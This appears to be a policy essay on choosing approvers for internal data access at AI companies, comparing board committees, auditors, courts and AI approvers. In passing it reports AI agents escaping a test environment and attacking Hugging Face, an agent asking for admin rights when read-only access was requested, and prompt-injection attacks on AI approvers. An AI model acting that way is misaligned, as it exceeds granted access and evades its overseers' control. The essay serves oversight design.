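OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, is now part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and can require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of independence than a written policy, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

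The same campaigners found several weaknesses. The members are part-time, and there was no public evidence that any staff worked for them on oversight. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to designate a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so by September 2026. Two recently appointed directors ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

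In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaigners also could not tell whether the company had told the committee about earlier containment failures before then. Not For Private Gain relies on public information, so the committee may have had staff and briefings that outsiders don't know about. But part-time directors can hardly demand the records of an incident that nobody has told them about.

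A committee like this would be too slow to decide on a request for access to 50,000 conversations while the detector is failing. It is better suited to appointing the approver, hearing appeals and deciding requests from the chief executive.

### Internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that AI developers set up internal audit departments, which banks and listed companies have had for decades. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work. They report directly to the board and are meant to have unrestricted access to information. Assessing a model's dangerous abilities would require scarce specialists, but ordinary IT auditors could examine much of its access control and logging.

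The company can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or put an internal head of audit in charge of outside specialists. Employees carry less risk of leaks than an outside firm but look less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because the company can keep the most sensitive material with its own staff and still get an outside opinion.

Auditors would have a better claim to independence than an ordinary internal team, and better access to records than most outsiders. But the proposal is for them to review controls, and if they also approved access, they would be reviewing their own decisions. A company would do better to appoint a separate approver who reports to the board, as the auditors would, and have the auditors examine a sample of the approver's decisions.

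### Outside bodies and judges

An outside body can be independent of the developer's management and still lack the power to inspect its systems. The UK AI Security Institute has technical staff and a government budget, but it tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But an approver whose access depends on such negotiations can't guarantee that it will be able to verify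 anything.

Governments can also put pressure on an approver. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has since said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, but argues that a proper process has published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for them. Without these, a developer's treatment may depend on its relationship with the White House. The reviewing body would then fail the *Prokuratuur* test, even if it were independent of the developer.

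De Mooy points out that under US export controls, the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. A developer could likewise publish which requests go to an outside approver without revealing what its filters catch.

Developers can't yet choose from an established profession of outside approvers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for two California bills that could help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A firm that the developer pays may worry about losing the contract if it refuses too often. The board committee could reduce that worry by hiring the firm for a fixed term of several years and barring executives from ending the contract.

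A judge is the hardest approver for a company to pressure and can order people to produce documents. Judges know the least about misuse detectors, though they can appoint an expert. They decide legal claims, and a company generally has no procedure for asking one whether an engineer may read the company's logs. The table compares all these approvers on the same scale, and its times are rough estimates.

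| Approver | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss them | Could they refuse the chief executive? | Do they understand the system? | Can they demand records? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colleague** | Management | Hardly ever | Very well | Often has access already | Minutes |
| **Separate internal team** | Management, unless the board protects it | Only with the board's support | Well | Yes, if company rules allow it | Hours or days |
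| **OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** (April 2025 rules) | The chief executive or a delegate | No, it only advises | Well | Receives reports and can request more tests | Days, with a fast track |
| **Board committee, such as OpenAI's** | The board | Yes | Depends on its members and staff | Yes, if it knows what to ask for | Days or weeks |
| **Internal audit** (reviews only) | Reports to the board | Can report a problem but not block access | Controls well; models with specialist help | Yes, by design | Weeks; faster for urgent reviews |
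| **Outside body** | A government, or the developer under a contract | Yes, if law or contract gives it a veto | Varies widely | Only with legal or contractual power | Days or weeks |
| **Judge** | The state | Yes | Poorly without an expert | Yes | Hours for an urgent warrant, months in a lawsuit |

### The case for internal approvers

The arguments for keeping approval inside the company are knowledge, speed and secrecy. An internal approver can look at the detector, talk to the person who built it, and decide the same afternoon. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector has studied AI safety much more than the government has. Approvers also have to see thresholds and filters that would help an attacker, so each extra person adds a risk of leaks.

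These are good arguments for involving insiders, but they don't settle who should decide. A specialist from another team could explain to an outside approver why the privacy-preserving tool is too coarse, and the approver could weigh that explanation against the users' privacy. Secrecy is manageable too, since judicial commissioners already handle state secrets, and Gomez and colleagues describe secure rooms and time-limited access for auditors. Matching insiders' speed is harder, because an outside approver would have to be on call, which is affordable only if few requests need outside approval.

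People who know a system best can still make bad decisions about it. On 27 June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping the test was not required. The agents then attacked Hugging Face in July. The case doesn't prove that an outsider would have stopped the test.

For most requests, an internal approver is the best choice if the board committee appoints them for a fixed term and only the committee can dismiss them. They also need the right to search the logs themselves. The arrangement stops working when a senior executive wants the access or most of the committee depends on that executive.

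### AI models as approvers

Developers already use models to check other models' work afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reviews about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. An obvious next step is to have a model approve requests in advance. A model has no career to protect and could read the whole incident record in seconds, including awkward entries buried deep in it.

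An AI approver has little independence from the developer, which trains it, writes its instructions and can replace it. An executive who dislikes a refusal could have someone change the approver's prompt, so changes to the approver would also need independent approval. If the applicant is an AI agent built on the same model, both may overlook the same problem. A request can also contain text that manipulates the approver. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports tests of two unprotected agents on a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against one agent and 28.5% against the other. Those agents were carrying out tasks, but an approver reading a long application faces a similar danger.

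The same October 2026 study tested models as approvers of AI agents' actions, such as exporting data or granting access. The approver read only the transcript of the agent's work. When Fayyazi and colleagues told it to deny unclear cases, it prevented violations but blocked authorised work. When it could pass unclear cases to a person, the system still prevented violations without blocking that work, and the person saw only 25% of the requests. This division of labour is promising, but the researchers tested it on recorded requests with simulated tools. In those tests, a single fact, such as a line in a policy, also decided whether each action was allowed, whereas no single fact decides whether repairing a detector justifies reading 50,000 conversations.

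The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has set a legal limit on automated approval in one area. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21), the French copyright authority Hadopi wanted to match internet addresses with the names of people suspected of sharing protected works. France's highest administrative court thought prior review was nearly impracticable for so many requests. The CJEU (2024) allowed access to the names without prior review on strict conditions. Providers had to keep names, internet addresses and traffic data strictly separate, and officials could use the data only to identify suspects.

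The court required prior review only in repeat cases. A court or independent body must review the request before officials link a repeat suspect's name to the titles of the works, which could reveal a good deal about that person's private life. That review "cannot be entirely automated". An independent body must also check the data system at regular intervals.

La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that brought the case, criticised the ruling in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) as a major U-turn that authorised mass automated access without prior review, even for petty purposes. The group has a point, because the court dealt with the volume of access mostly by dropping prior review for ordinary cases. That is defensible only if the data is kept separate in practice, which is presumably why the court required regular checks.

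The ruling concerns a public authority and does not cover a company's internal approvals. But a developer with thousands of requests could follow the same approach by making routine access reveal very little and using human approvers when the records are private. The words "cannot be entirely automated" allow a model to sort requests and point out gaps. They don't specify how much a person must do, but clicking "agree" on 500 recommendations a day would hardly count as a review.

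Human approvers can also rely too much on a machine. The analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, described by Help Net Security, warns that people who review an AI agent's code tend to accept the agent's explanation of it. An approver could reduce this risk by looking at the requested access and the relevant logs before reading the agent's reasons.

### Which approver for which request

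| Request | Recommended approver | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Small samples and routine changes** | A colleague from another project, or an AI model that applies a fixed rule and passes unclear cases to a person | Use the internal approver if audits find careless approvals or people split up large requests |
| **Large or identifiable sets of conversations; changes to live detectors or filters; standing permissions for AI agents** | An internal approver whom the board committee appoints and only it can dismiss | Use an outside approver if executives have punished a refusal, or if the company is too small to have a separate team |
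| **Changes to what a flagship model learns, or to the approval system itself** | A double lock: the responsible executive, then the internal approver | Replace the internal approver with an outside one if the change could give one person or group hidden control of the model |
| **Any request from the chief executive or another senior figure** | The board committee, with its own technical adviser | Use an outside body if most members also run the company or do business with it |
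| **Disputes over access for outside evaluators** | An outside body that both sides accept in advance | Let the developer decide small requests if the evaluator can appeal |
| **Conversations sought by police or litigants** | A judge | In a lawsuit, add a representative for the users if neither party shares their interests |

Whoever approves access should also be able to end it. Otherwise, an approver who learned that an engineer with approved access had copied conversations to a laptop would have to ask the engineer's manager to intervene. Help Net Security reports that the public documents of leading developers name a role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is finished, but no role that would withdraw that approval.

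The engineer's request belongs in the second row. The internal approver could consult a detector specialist from another team and let the engineer start on an initial 500 conversations the same day. If the approver refused the rest, the engineer's manager could appeal to the board committee, but not to the chief executive. Better evidence about AI approvers, especially from live requests that give deliberately misleading reasons, would justify giving them more of the work in the first row, but it would not be enough to move the second row to them, because the company would still control the model.

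## Writing and deciding a request

An approver who can search the logs still needs to know what to look for, and usually starts with the application. The applicant should state the exact data or setting requested, the purpose, why less access would not be enough, the people and tools involved, the duration, the risks, any facts against the request and any earlier refusals, and should name the source of each claim.

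### The completed form

An honest engineer might fill in the form like this. The figures are hypothetical.

| Question | The engineer's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact data** | 50,000 consumer conversations, picked at random from the past 28 days, with account names so that the team can link messages from the same person; read only | The database query, attached |
| **Purpose** | Find out why the misuse detector misses fraud. It caught 91% of a set of known fraud conversations in August and 74% last week. The team would then train the detector on some of the conversations and switch on the repaired version | Both test reports, attached |
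| **Why less would not do** | About 1 conversation in 1,000 contains fraud that the detector missed, so 50,000 should yield the 50 examples needed for a repair | The rate comes from last year's repair; nobody has checked it since |
| **People and tools** | The engineer and one teammate, both named; the analysis server; an AI agent that sorts conversations by topic | The team leader |
| **Duration** | 30 days | The engineer's estimate; the last repair took 12 days |
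| **Risks** | Two people will see private matters, such as illnesses and debts, from up to 50,000 users. Copies could remain on the analysis server | The storage team confirmed last week that automatic deletion does not cover that server |
| **Facts against the request** | The company has a tool that reports patterns without showing anyone the text. A colleague tried it for two hours and found it too coarse. Nobody has tried starting from accounts that the company has already banned for fraud | The colleague, named, has read and confirmed this answer; test notes attached |
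| **Earlier refusals** | In June the approver refused a request for 20,000 conversations because the team had no program to remove names. It now has one | The June decision, attached |

The approver learns from the right-hand column that the rate of 1 in 1,000 is a year old and that the engineer has asked for more than twice as much time as the last repair took. The column works like the FBI's rule on supporting documents (see "Finding omitted facts and misleading reasons"), and the colleague's confirmation follows the courts' guidance on second-hand statements.

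The software should require an entry in the box for facts against the request. An engineer who found none should have to describe where they looked, because anyone can truthfully write "none known" without looking.

Police in Utah apply for search warrants on an electronic form that is less demanding in this respect. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) reports that the officer picks a template with standard wording, then fills in the circumstances, their own qualifications (known as the "Hero Statement"), the facts that justify the warrant, and the people, places and items to search. None of these fields is for facts against the warrant.

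### A vague version

The engineer could also have written: "We need access to conversation logs to improve safety. Relevant staff will use the data for as long as necessary, in line with company policy. Alternatives were considered."

| Phrase | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "conversation logs" | The number of conversations, and the names attached to them |
| "to improve safety" | The specific fault, and the plan to train a detector on users' conversations |
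| "relevant staff" | The AI agent, and anyone who joins the team later |
| "for as long as necessary" | The fact that the last repair took 12 days |
| "in line with company policy" | The gap in automatic deletion |
| "Alternatives were considered" | Who considered them, and that one colleague spent two hours on one of them |
| No mention | The refusal in June |

Every phrase is arguably true, so nobody could later accuse the engineer of lying. The approver should send the request back rather than guess the details, because a permission based on it would be just as vague.

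De Figueiredo and colleagues found an example of this in Utah. An officer, apparently looking for evidence of drug offences on a phone, had put the wrong details in the form. The judge spent 39 seconds on the application and seems to have copied those details into the warrant, which allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but did not name the owner. Read literally, the warrant covered anyone's phone of that description.

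The full form would be excessive for small requests. An engineer who wants a colleague's approval to read 100 conversations with names removed could state just which data they need, why they need it and when their access would end.

### Requests from AI agents

When an AI agent makes or drafts a request, a named employee should sign it. By signing, the employee confirms that they have checked the claims against their sources and takes responsibility for any that are false or incomplete. The obvious signer is whoever gave the agent its task. That person should stay responsible even if the agent passes the work to other agents. Otherwise, a chain of agents could produce a request that nobody at the company has read.

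The form should also state which model and version will use the access, what instructions the agent received, and any earlier misuse of access by the same model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the US government define which behaviours disqualify a model from access and how to withdraw its permissions. A company would need the same rules, and the approver could apply them only if the form identified the model.

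The person who signs should compare the agent's task with the permission it requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's programming agent, describes a case from inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. A person who looked only at the harmless stated purpose could have missed it.

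AI drafting also makes requests easier to submit. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that when American police had to apply for warrants in person, the time and effort discouraged weak applications, and that electronic systems have removed this obstacle. An AI agent can reduce the effort further by writing a fluent paragraph about alternatives that nobody tried. A company could restore some of the effort by requiring employees to write the answers about alternatives and adverse facts themselves, although an agent could help search the records. It should also count the requests each employee signs, to identify anyone who signs too many to check, such as 200 a day.

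### Deciding in order

An approver should work through the questions in a fixed order and refuse or narrow the request as soon as one has no good answer. A strong purpose does not excuse an applicant who ignored a less intrusive method. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme for AI systems with a similar rule. A system must normally reach the threshold on every measure, and missing evidence leads to refusal or human review. The scheme is one author's untested design and concerns permission to use a system, but its rule also suits access requests.

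The approver first checks that the engineer is allowed to make this kind of request, that the approver is allowed to decide it, and that the company's promises to its users permit the access. Some of the 50,000 conversations probably come from users who have told the company not to train on their data. Even if the company's policy lets staff read those conversations, the team could not turn them into training examples for the detector, so the approver excludes them.

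The next part of the request is its purpose. Finding out why the detector's catch rate for fraud fell from 91% to 74% is a much better purpose than "improving safety", which almost any access could do. The specific purpose helps the approver judge which conversations are relevant and when the work is finished. The approver opens both test reports and confirms the figures.

To judge necessity, the approver asks whether the engineer could achieve the same thing with less access. Nobody has tried starting from accounts that the company has already banned for fraud. If 1 in 40 conversations from those accounts contains fraud that the detector missed, 2,000 conversations would yield 50 examples, as many as the engineer hoped to find in 50,000 random ones. A program could select them without showing anyone the text. But the company may have found those accounts through victims' complaints, in which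 case the sample would lack fraud that victims don't notice. The engineer can request more conversations if the smaller sample is too narrow.

Proportionality is a separate question from necessity because necessary access can still do more harm than good. If the only way to catch slightly more spam were to read people's conversations about their medical treatment, the approver should refuse. Fraud is more serious because people can lose their savings, and this detector now misses about a quarter of the known cases. That justifies letting two engineers read 2,000 conversations without names, but hardly 50,000 with names. Some harm remains even without names, because people often reveal who they are in what they write.

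By this point the approver knows which facts the decision depends on and can look for missing ones. It helps to imagine what a user would ask, such as whether the AI agent that sorts the conversations keeps copies of them. The engineer doesn't know, so the approver asks the team that runs the agent and learns that it stores its working notes for 90 days. Two engineers who each read about 200 conversations per working day can finish all 2,000 in five days, so they don't need the agent.

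The approver then sets conditions. Saparning recommends writing them in a form that software can check, which is a useful test of whether a condition means anything. Software can enforce an end date or block exports, but it can't check that engineers will "handle the data responsibly".

Finally, the approver writes down the reasons, including for an approval. If an auditor later discovers an omitted fact, the written reasons will help to show whether it was material. The decision might read:

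> I approve part of this request. I have seen both test reports, which show that the detector's catch rate for fraud has fallen from 91% to 74%. The two named engineers may read 2,000 conversations from accounts that we have banned for fraud, excluding users who have opted out of training. A program will first replace names, contact details and account numbers with labels, using the same label for the same person so that the engineers can follow a pattern across messages. The engineers may start on 500 today and read the rest once someone outside the team has checked that the program works. Their access ends automatically after seven days. They may not export the text or use the AI sorting agent. They must delete their copies from the analysis server, and the storage team will confirm the deletion. They may use the examples to train the detector but not the chatbot. I refuse the other 48,000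 conversations because nobody has tried a smaller sample. Once I have seen the repaired detector's test results, I will decide whether the team can switch it on.

Approvers don't always have to give reasons for approving a request. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah to make judges explain in writing why they had approved a search warrant. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, who reviews ministers' authorisations for two intelligence agencies, writes decisions that effectively form a public record. The Canadian Press (2026) quotes the commissioner as saying the agencies have responded to these decisions with adjustments or more information.

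Most adults could read the engineer's completed form in under two minutes. The approver then reached the narrower decision mostly by opening the reports, questioning another team and considering a different sample. An approver with only three minutes per request would have had to skip nearly all of that work.

### How long judges spend on search warrants

Utah's electronic search warrant system records to the second when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues used these records to study about 33,500 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Excluding applications that police withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, including the time a judge needed to prepare the warrant. More than one in ten reviews took a minute or less.

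Judges spent longer on the applications they refused, with a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds. The researchers think judges expect to approve an application and finish quickly if everything looks normal. The judges on duty also had to handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often late at night.

One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words, so to read all of it the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, though judges probably read legal documents faster. A quick decision can still be careful, because much of the wording is standard and an experienced judge knows which parts matter. In the raw data, the length of an application had no meaningful relationship with the time a judge spent on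 it. After controlling for other factors, an extra 600 words added about a minute.

They also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several that gave weak grounds or none. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat and wanted DNA samples from two suspects. The officers did not explain what the DNA had to do with the gun, but a judge approved the request.

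Utah's courts dispute the study. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes a statement that the researchers did not correct inaccuracies the courts had pointed out almost a year before publication. The courts' data put the average review at about 12 minutes. The gap is smaller than it seems, because the researchers' figure of three minutes is a median. Their average was about nine minutes, even without the 17 most extreme cases. Some applications stayed open for hours, which raised the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical review. The courts' complaint about inaccurate data is harder for outsiders to assess.

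### The US surveillance court and the UK commissioners

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used to have a reputation as a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017. In the latest figures, the approval rate depends heavily on what one counts.

The government must send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. It can change or withdraw the application if the court raises concerns. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved all of them, including eight (about 3%) that it modified.

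By contrast, the court changed or refused 39% of the 257 applications the government first proposed, which included some for physical searches alone. It granted 157, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. A 2015 law requires the courts' administrators to publish these figures every year, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains.

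The 39% figure is good evidence that somebody reads the drafts, but weaker evidence that the court catches the important problems, partly because the government might ask for more than it needs if it expects the court to cut the request. Judges can also question only what they can see, as the Carter Page case showed.

Britain's judicial commissioners also refused few applications in 2023, as in previous years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts more than 300,000 authorised applications and warrants in 2024. The total includes requests for communications data, such as who called whom, which IPCO's staff can approve. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports that applicants consistently show a good understanding of the law, which would explain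 a low refusal rate.

The same report describes growing pressure on the approvers. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024 and became more complex. Meanwhile, IPCO reduced the number of judicial commissioners and the days they work, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%. More applicants were using a priority label meant only for urgent operational needs. IPCO warned that further cuts could slow decisions or make inspections fewer and shallower, though none of this proves that reviews have become less careful.

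Canada's Intelligence Commissioner approved 13 of 14 authorisations in full in 2025, also a rate of 93%, and approved the other in part. However, the commissioner decides 14 cases a year and writes reasons, whereas a Utah judge works through a queue of warrants on a phone.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Many programmers now approve requests all day from an AI agent such as Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts; Resilient Cyber had cited 93% earlier in the year. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

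Most of the commands are harmless, so users might be right to approve 97% of them. Anthropic tested whether people notice the dangerous ones, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

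The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than ordinary users, who may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. On the other hand, a danger is harder for an approver to spot when it lies in a fact the applicant left out than when it is visible in the text, as in a command that deletes a database.

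Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial proposal than with a stream of small ones, which supports putting the engineer's whole project in a single request. The figure does not measure how well users spot danger, since many of them probably just wanted different code.

Showing people only the requests that need judgement can also reduce fatigue. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person. The engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode arrived, but still switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams. Anthropic also recommends that people keep manually reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

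### What a high approval rate can mean

An approver who agrees to 97 requests out of 100 may not be reading them, or may receive few weak requests because applicants know the standard or a manager has already screened them out. De Figueiredo and colleagues believe both explanations apply in Utah, but they could not work out how much each contributes. This was partly because the state does not keep the text of refused applications for long, so they had nothing to compare the approved ones with.

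A company can avoid this problem by keeping every draft, withdrawal and refusal from the start. Several measurements would then help distinguish careful from careless approval.

| Measurement | If approvers are careful and weak requests are rare | If approvers are careless | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes to drafts after questions** | Approvers ask questions, and applicants correct or withdraw the weaker drafts | Drafts go through unchanged | Applicants may ask for too much because they expect a cut |
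| **Test requests with a known flaw** | Approvers catch most of them | Approvers miss most of them | Obvious flaws are easier to catch than hidden ones |
| **A second review of approved requests by someone who hasn't seen the reasons** | The reviewer usually agrees | The reviewer often finds thin grounds | A false statement can fool both people |
| **Reading time and opened attachments** | Longer requests take longer, and approvers open the sources | Time hardly varies, and attachments stay closed | An open page doesn't prove that anyone is reading it |
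| **The same request sent to different approvers** | They reach similar decisions | The result depends on who is on duty and how tired they are | Reasonable people can disagree about borderline cases |

Test requests are the most direct of these, because the company knows the right answer in advance. Approvers should know that the tests exist but not which requests are tests, and the system must never grant the access if an approver wrongly approves one. A second review is better for borderline cases, where nobody can write down the right answer beforehand.

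Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. An engineer could likewise wait for a lenient approver's shift, so the company should assign requests at random. That would also make the comparison between approvers fairer.

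The researchers expected former prosecutors to be more likely than other judges to approve police requests for warrants, but found them less likely to do so. The study cannot show why. Still, a company that chose a privacy lawyer as an approver because it expected strictness, or a former engineer because it expected leniency, might also guess wrong.

Setting a target for refusals would also be a mistake. An approver who was short of the target at the end of the month could meet it by refusing sound requests, and engineers would start asking for 50,000 conversations when they needed 2,000.

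## Finding omitted facts and misleading reasons

Even a careful reading of a request may not reveal a fact that the applicant left out. Most ways of finding such facts need information from someone other than the applicant. The FBI's method instead relies on the applicant's own paperwork, and inspectors have examined it unusually closely.

### Tracing each claim to a document

The FBI introduced its Woods Procedures in April 2001, after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court raised concerns about errors in 75 surveillance applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes them. The agent requesting surveillance builds a "Woods File", which must contain a document supporting every factual claim in the application. The agent also searches FBI databases for certain facts, such as whether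 the target has ever been an FBI source (Carter Page's relationship was with the CIA). If the application relies on an informant, someone who knows the informant's record must confirm the description of the informant's reliability. The agent then signs a form affirming that every fact is accurate and documented, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too. A surveillance order lasts up to 90 days, and the agent must recheck all the old claims before each renewal.

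The Inspector General's staff visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications from more than 700 to test whether agents' files supported the claims in them. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020), the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether a file had ever existed. In each of the other 25, the inspectors found claims that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not support at all. They found about 20 problems per application on average, and about 65 in the worst. Some agents said they had checked only the new claims in a renewal because they had already checked the old ones the first time. In one case, the same errors passed from the first application into every renewal.

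The inspectors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole FBI. The Bureau later inventoried its files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, and at least 183 files, under 3%, were missing or incomplete. That is a much smaller share than four out of 29, so the sample may have been worse than average. However, the inventory did not test what was in the files.

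Most of the errors were small. The Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It judged four of them material and thought that none had affected the court's findings of probable cause. One error it considered immaterial was a statement that a target had returned from a country of concern, when the target had been on a different continent. The inspectors did not assess materiality themselves. Another 209 claims lacked proper support in the Woods File, but the FBI found support for them elsewhere.

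Two of the four material errors were omissions. One application stated that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. An agent could easily find a document to support the application's statement, because the target had made the remarks. The Woods Procedures require a document for each statement in the application, so they don't lead anyone to look for facts that were left out.

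The other omission was a required statement about an informant's reliability. A checklist can catch that kind of gap because reviewers know in advance that the statement should be there. According to the memorandum, the Woods Procedures "are not focused on affirming the completeness" of applications, and the inspectors did not look for omissions either. When FBI lawyers reviewed the same 29 applications again, this time also using the case files, they found 47 errors that the inspectors had not found, out of the 209 that the department reported.

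The FBI also had a yearly accuracy review, but it told each field office in advance which application it would check and let the office gather documents for the review. Reviewers still found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. FBI headquarters recorded that the reviews took place but did not analyse the results as a whole, so it missed years of warnings about its own procedures.

An AI company can make document tracing less work than it was for the FBI. If a request gives a detector's catch rate, software can link the figure to the test that produced it and rerun the test before a renewal. This would catch outdated figures, copying mistakes and invented claims, but not true figures that an applicant picked from a month that favours the request.

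### Letting the approver search the records

A public report, rather than an access request, provides the best recent example of what an AI company's internal records can reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

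Anthropic's public sentence was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

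METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic gave it both. It also received scores for unreleased models, training figures and staff surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews over roughly 11 weeks. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that its understanding of what might slow the company's progress "changed several times as we received more detailed information". An approver who spends ten minutes on the records could therefore reach the wrong conclusion and feel more confident than before reading them.

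Other METR staff had reviewed a different section of the same risk report with much less access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only that document can find a weak argument or a missing step, but can't tell whether the company's records contain something the document leaves out.

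Few approvers have 11 weeks to review a request, but most requests are narrower than the question METR was asking. A company could write a standard set of searches for each kind of request and run them automatically. For a change to a detector, the approver might see every alarm from the past 90 days, what the reviewers decided about each one, and any incident report that mentions the detector. The applicant should not choose the dates or the search terms.

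Outsiders have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. An internal approver doesn't have to publish anything, so secrecy is less of a problem as long as the approver's auditor can see the same records.

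Searching the records also fails when nobody at the company has noticed the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. During those months, an honest applicant could have described the company's safeguards incorrectly, and an approver who searched the incident log would probably have found nothing to contradict the description.

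### Appointing someone to argue against the request

In ordinary court cases, an opponent has a reason to look for what the applicant left out. A few legal systems try to recreate this scrutiny in secret proceedings. British special advocates, like those in the Agent X case, can challenge secret evidence, but once they have seen it they generally need permission to discuss the case with the person whose interests they represent. This is a serious handicap, because that person often knows the missing fact.

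A 2015 law lets the US surveillance court appoint outside advisers, mainly for cases that raise new or important legal questions. An omission is more likely to be in an application that looks routine, where the judge sees no need for an adviser.

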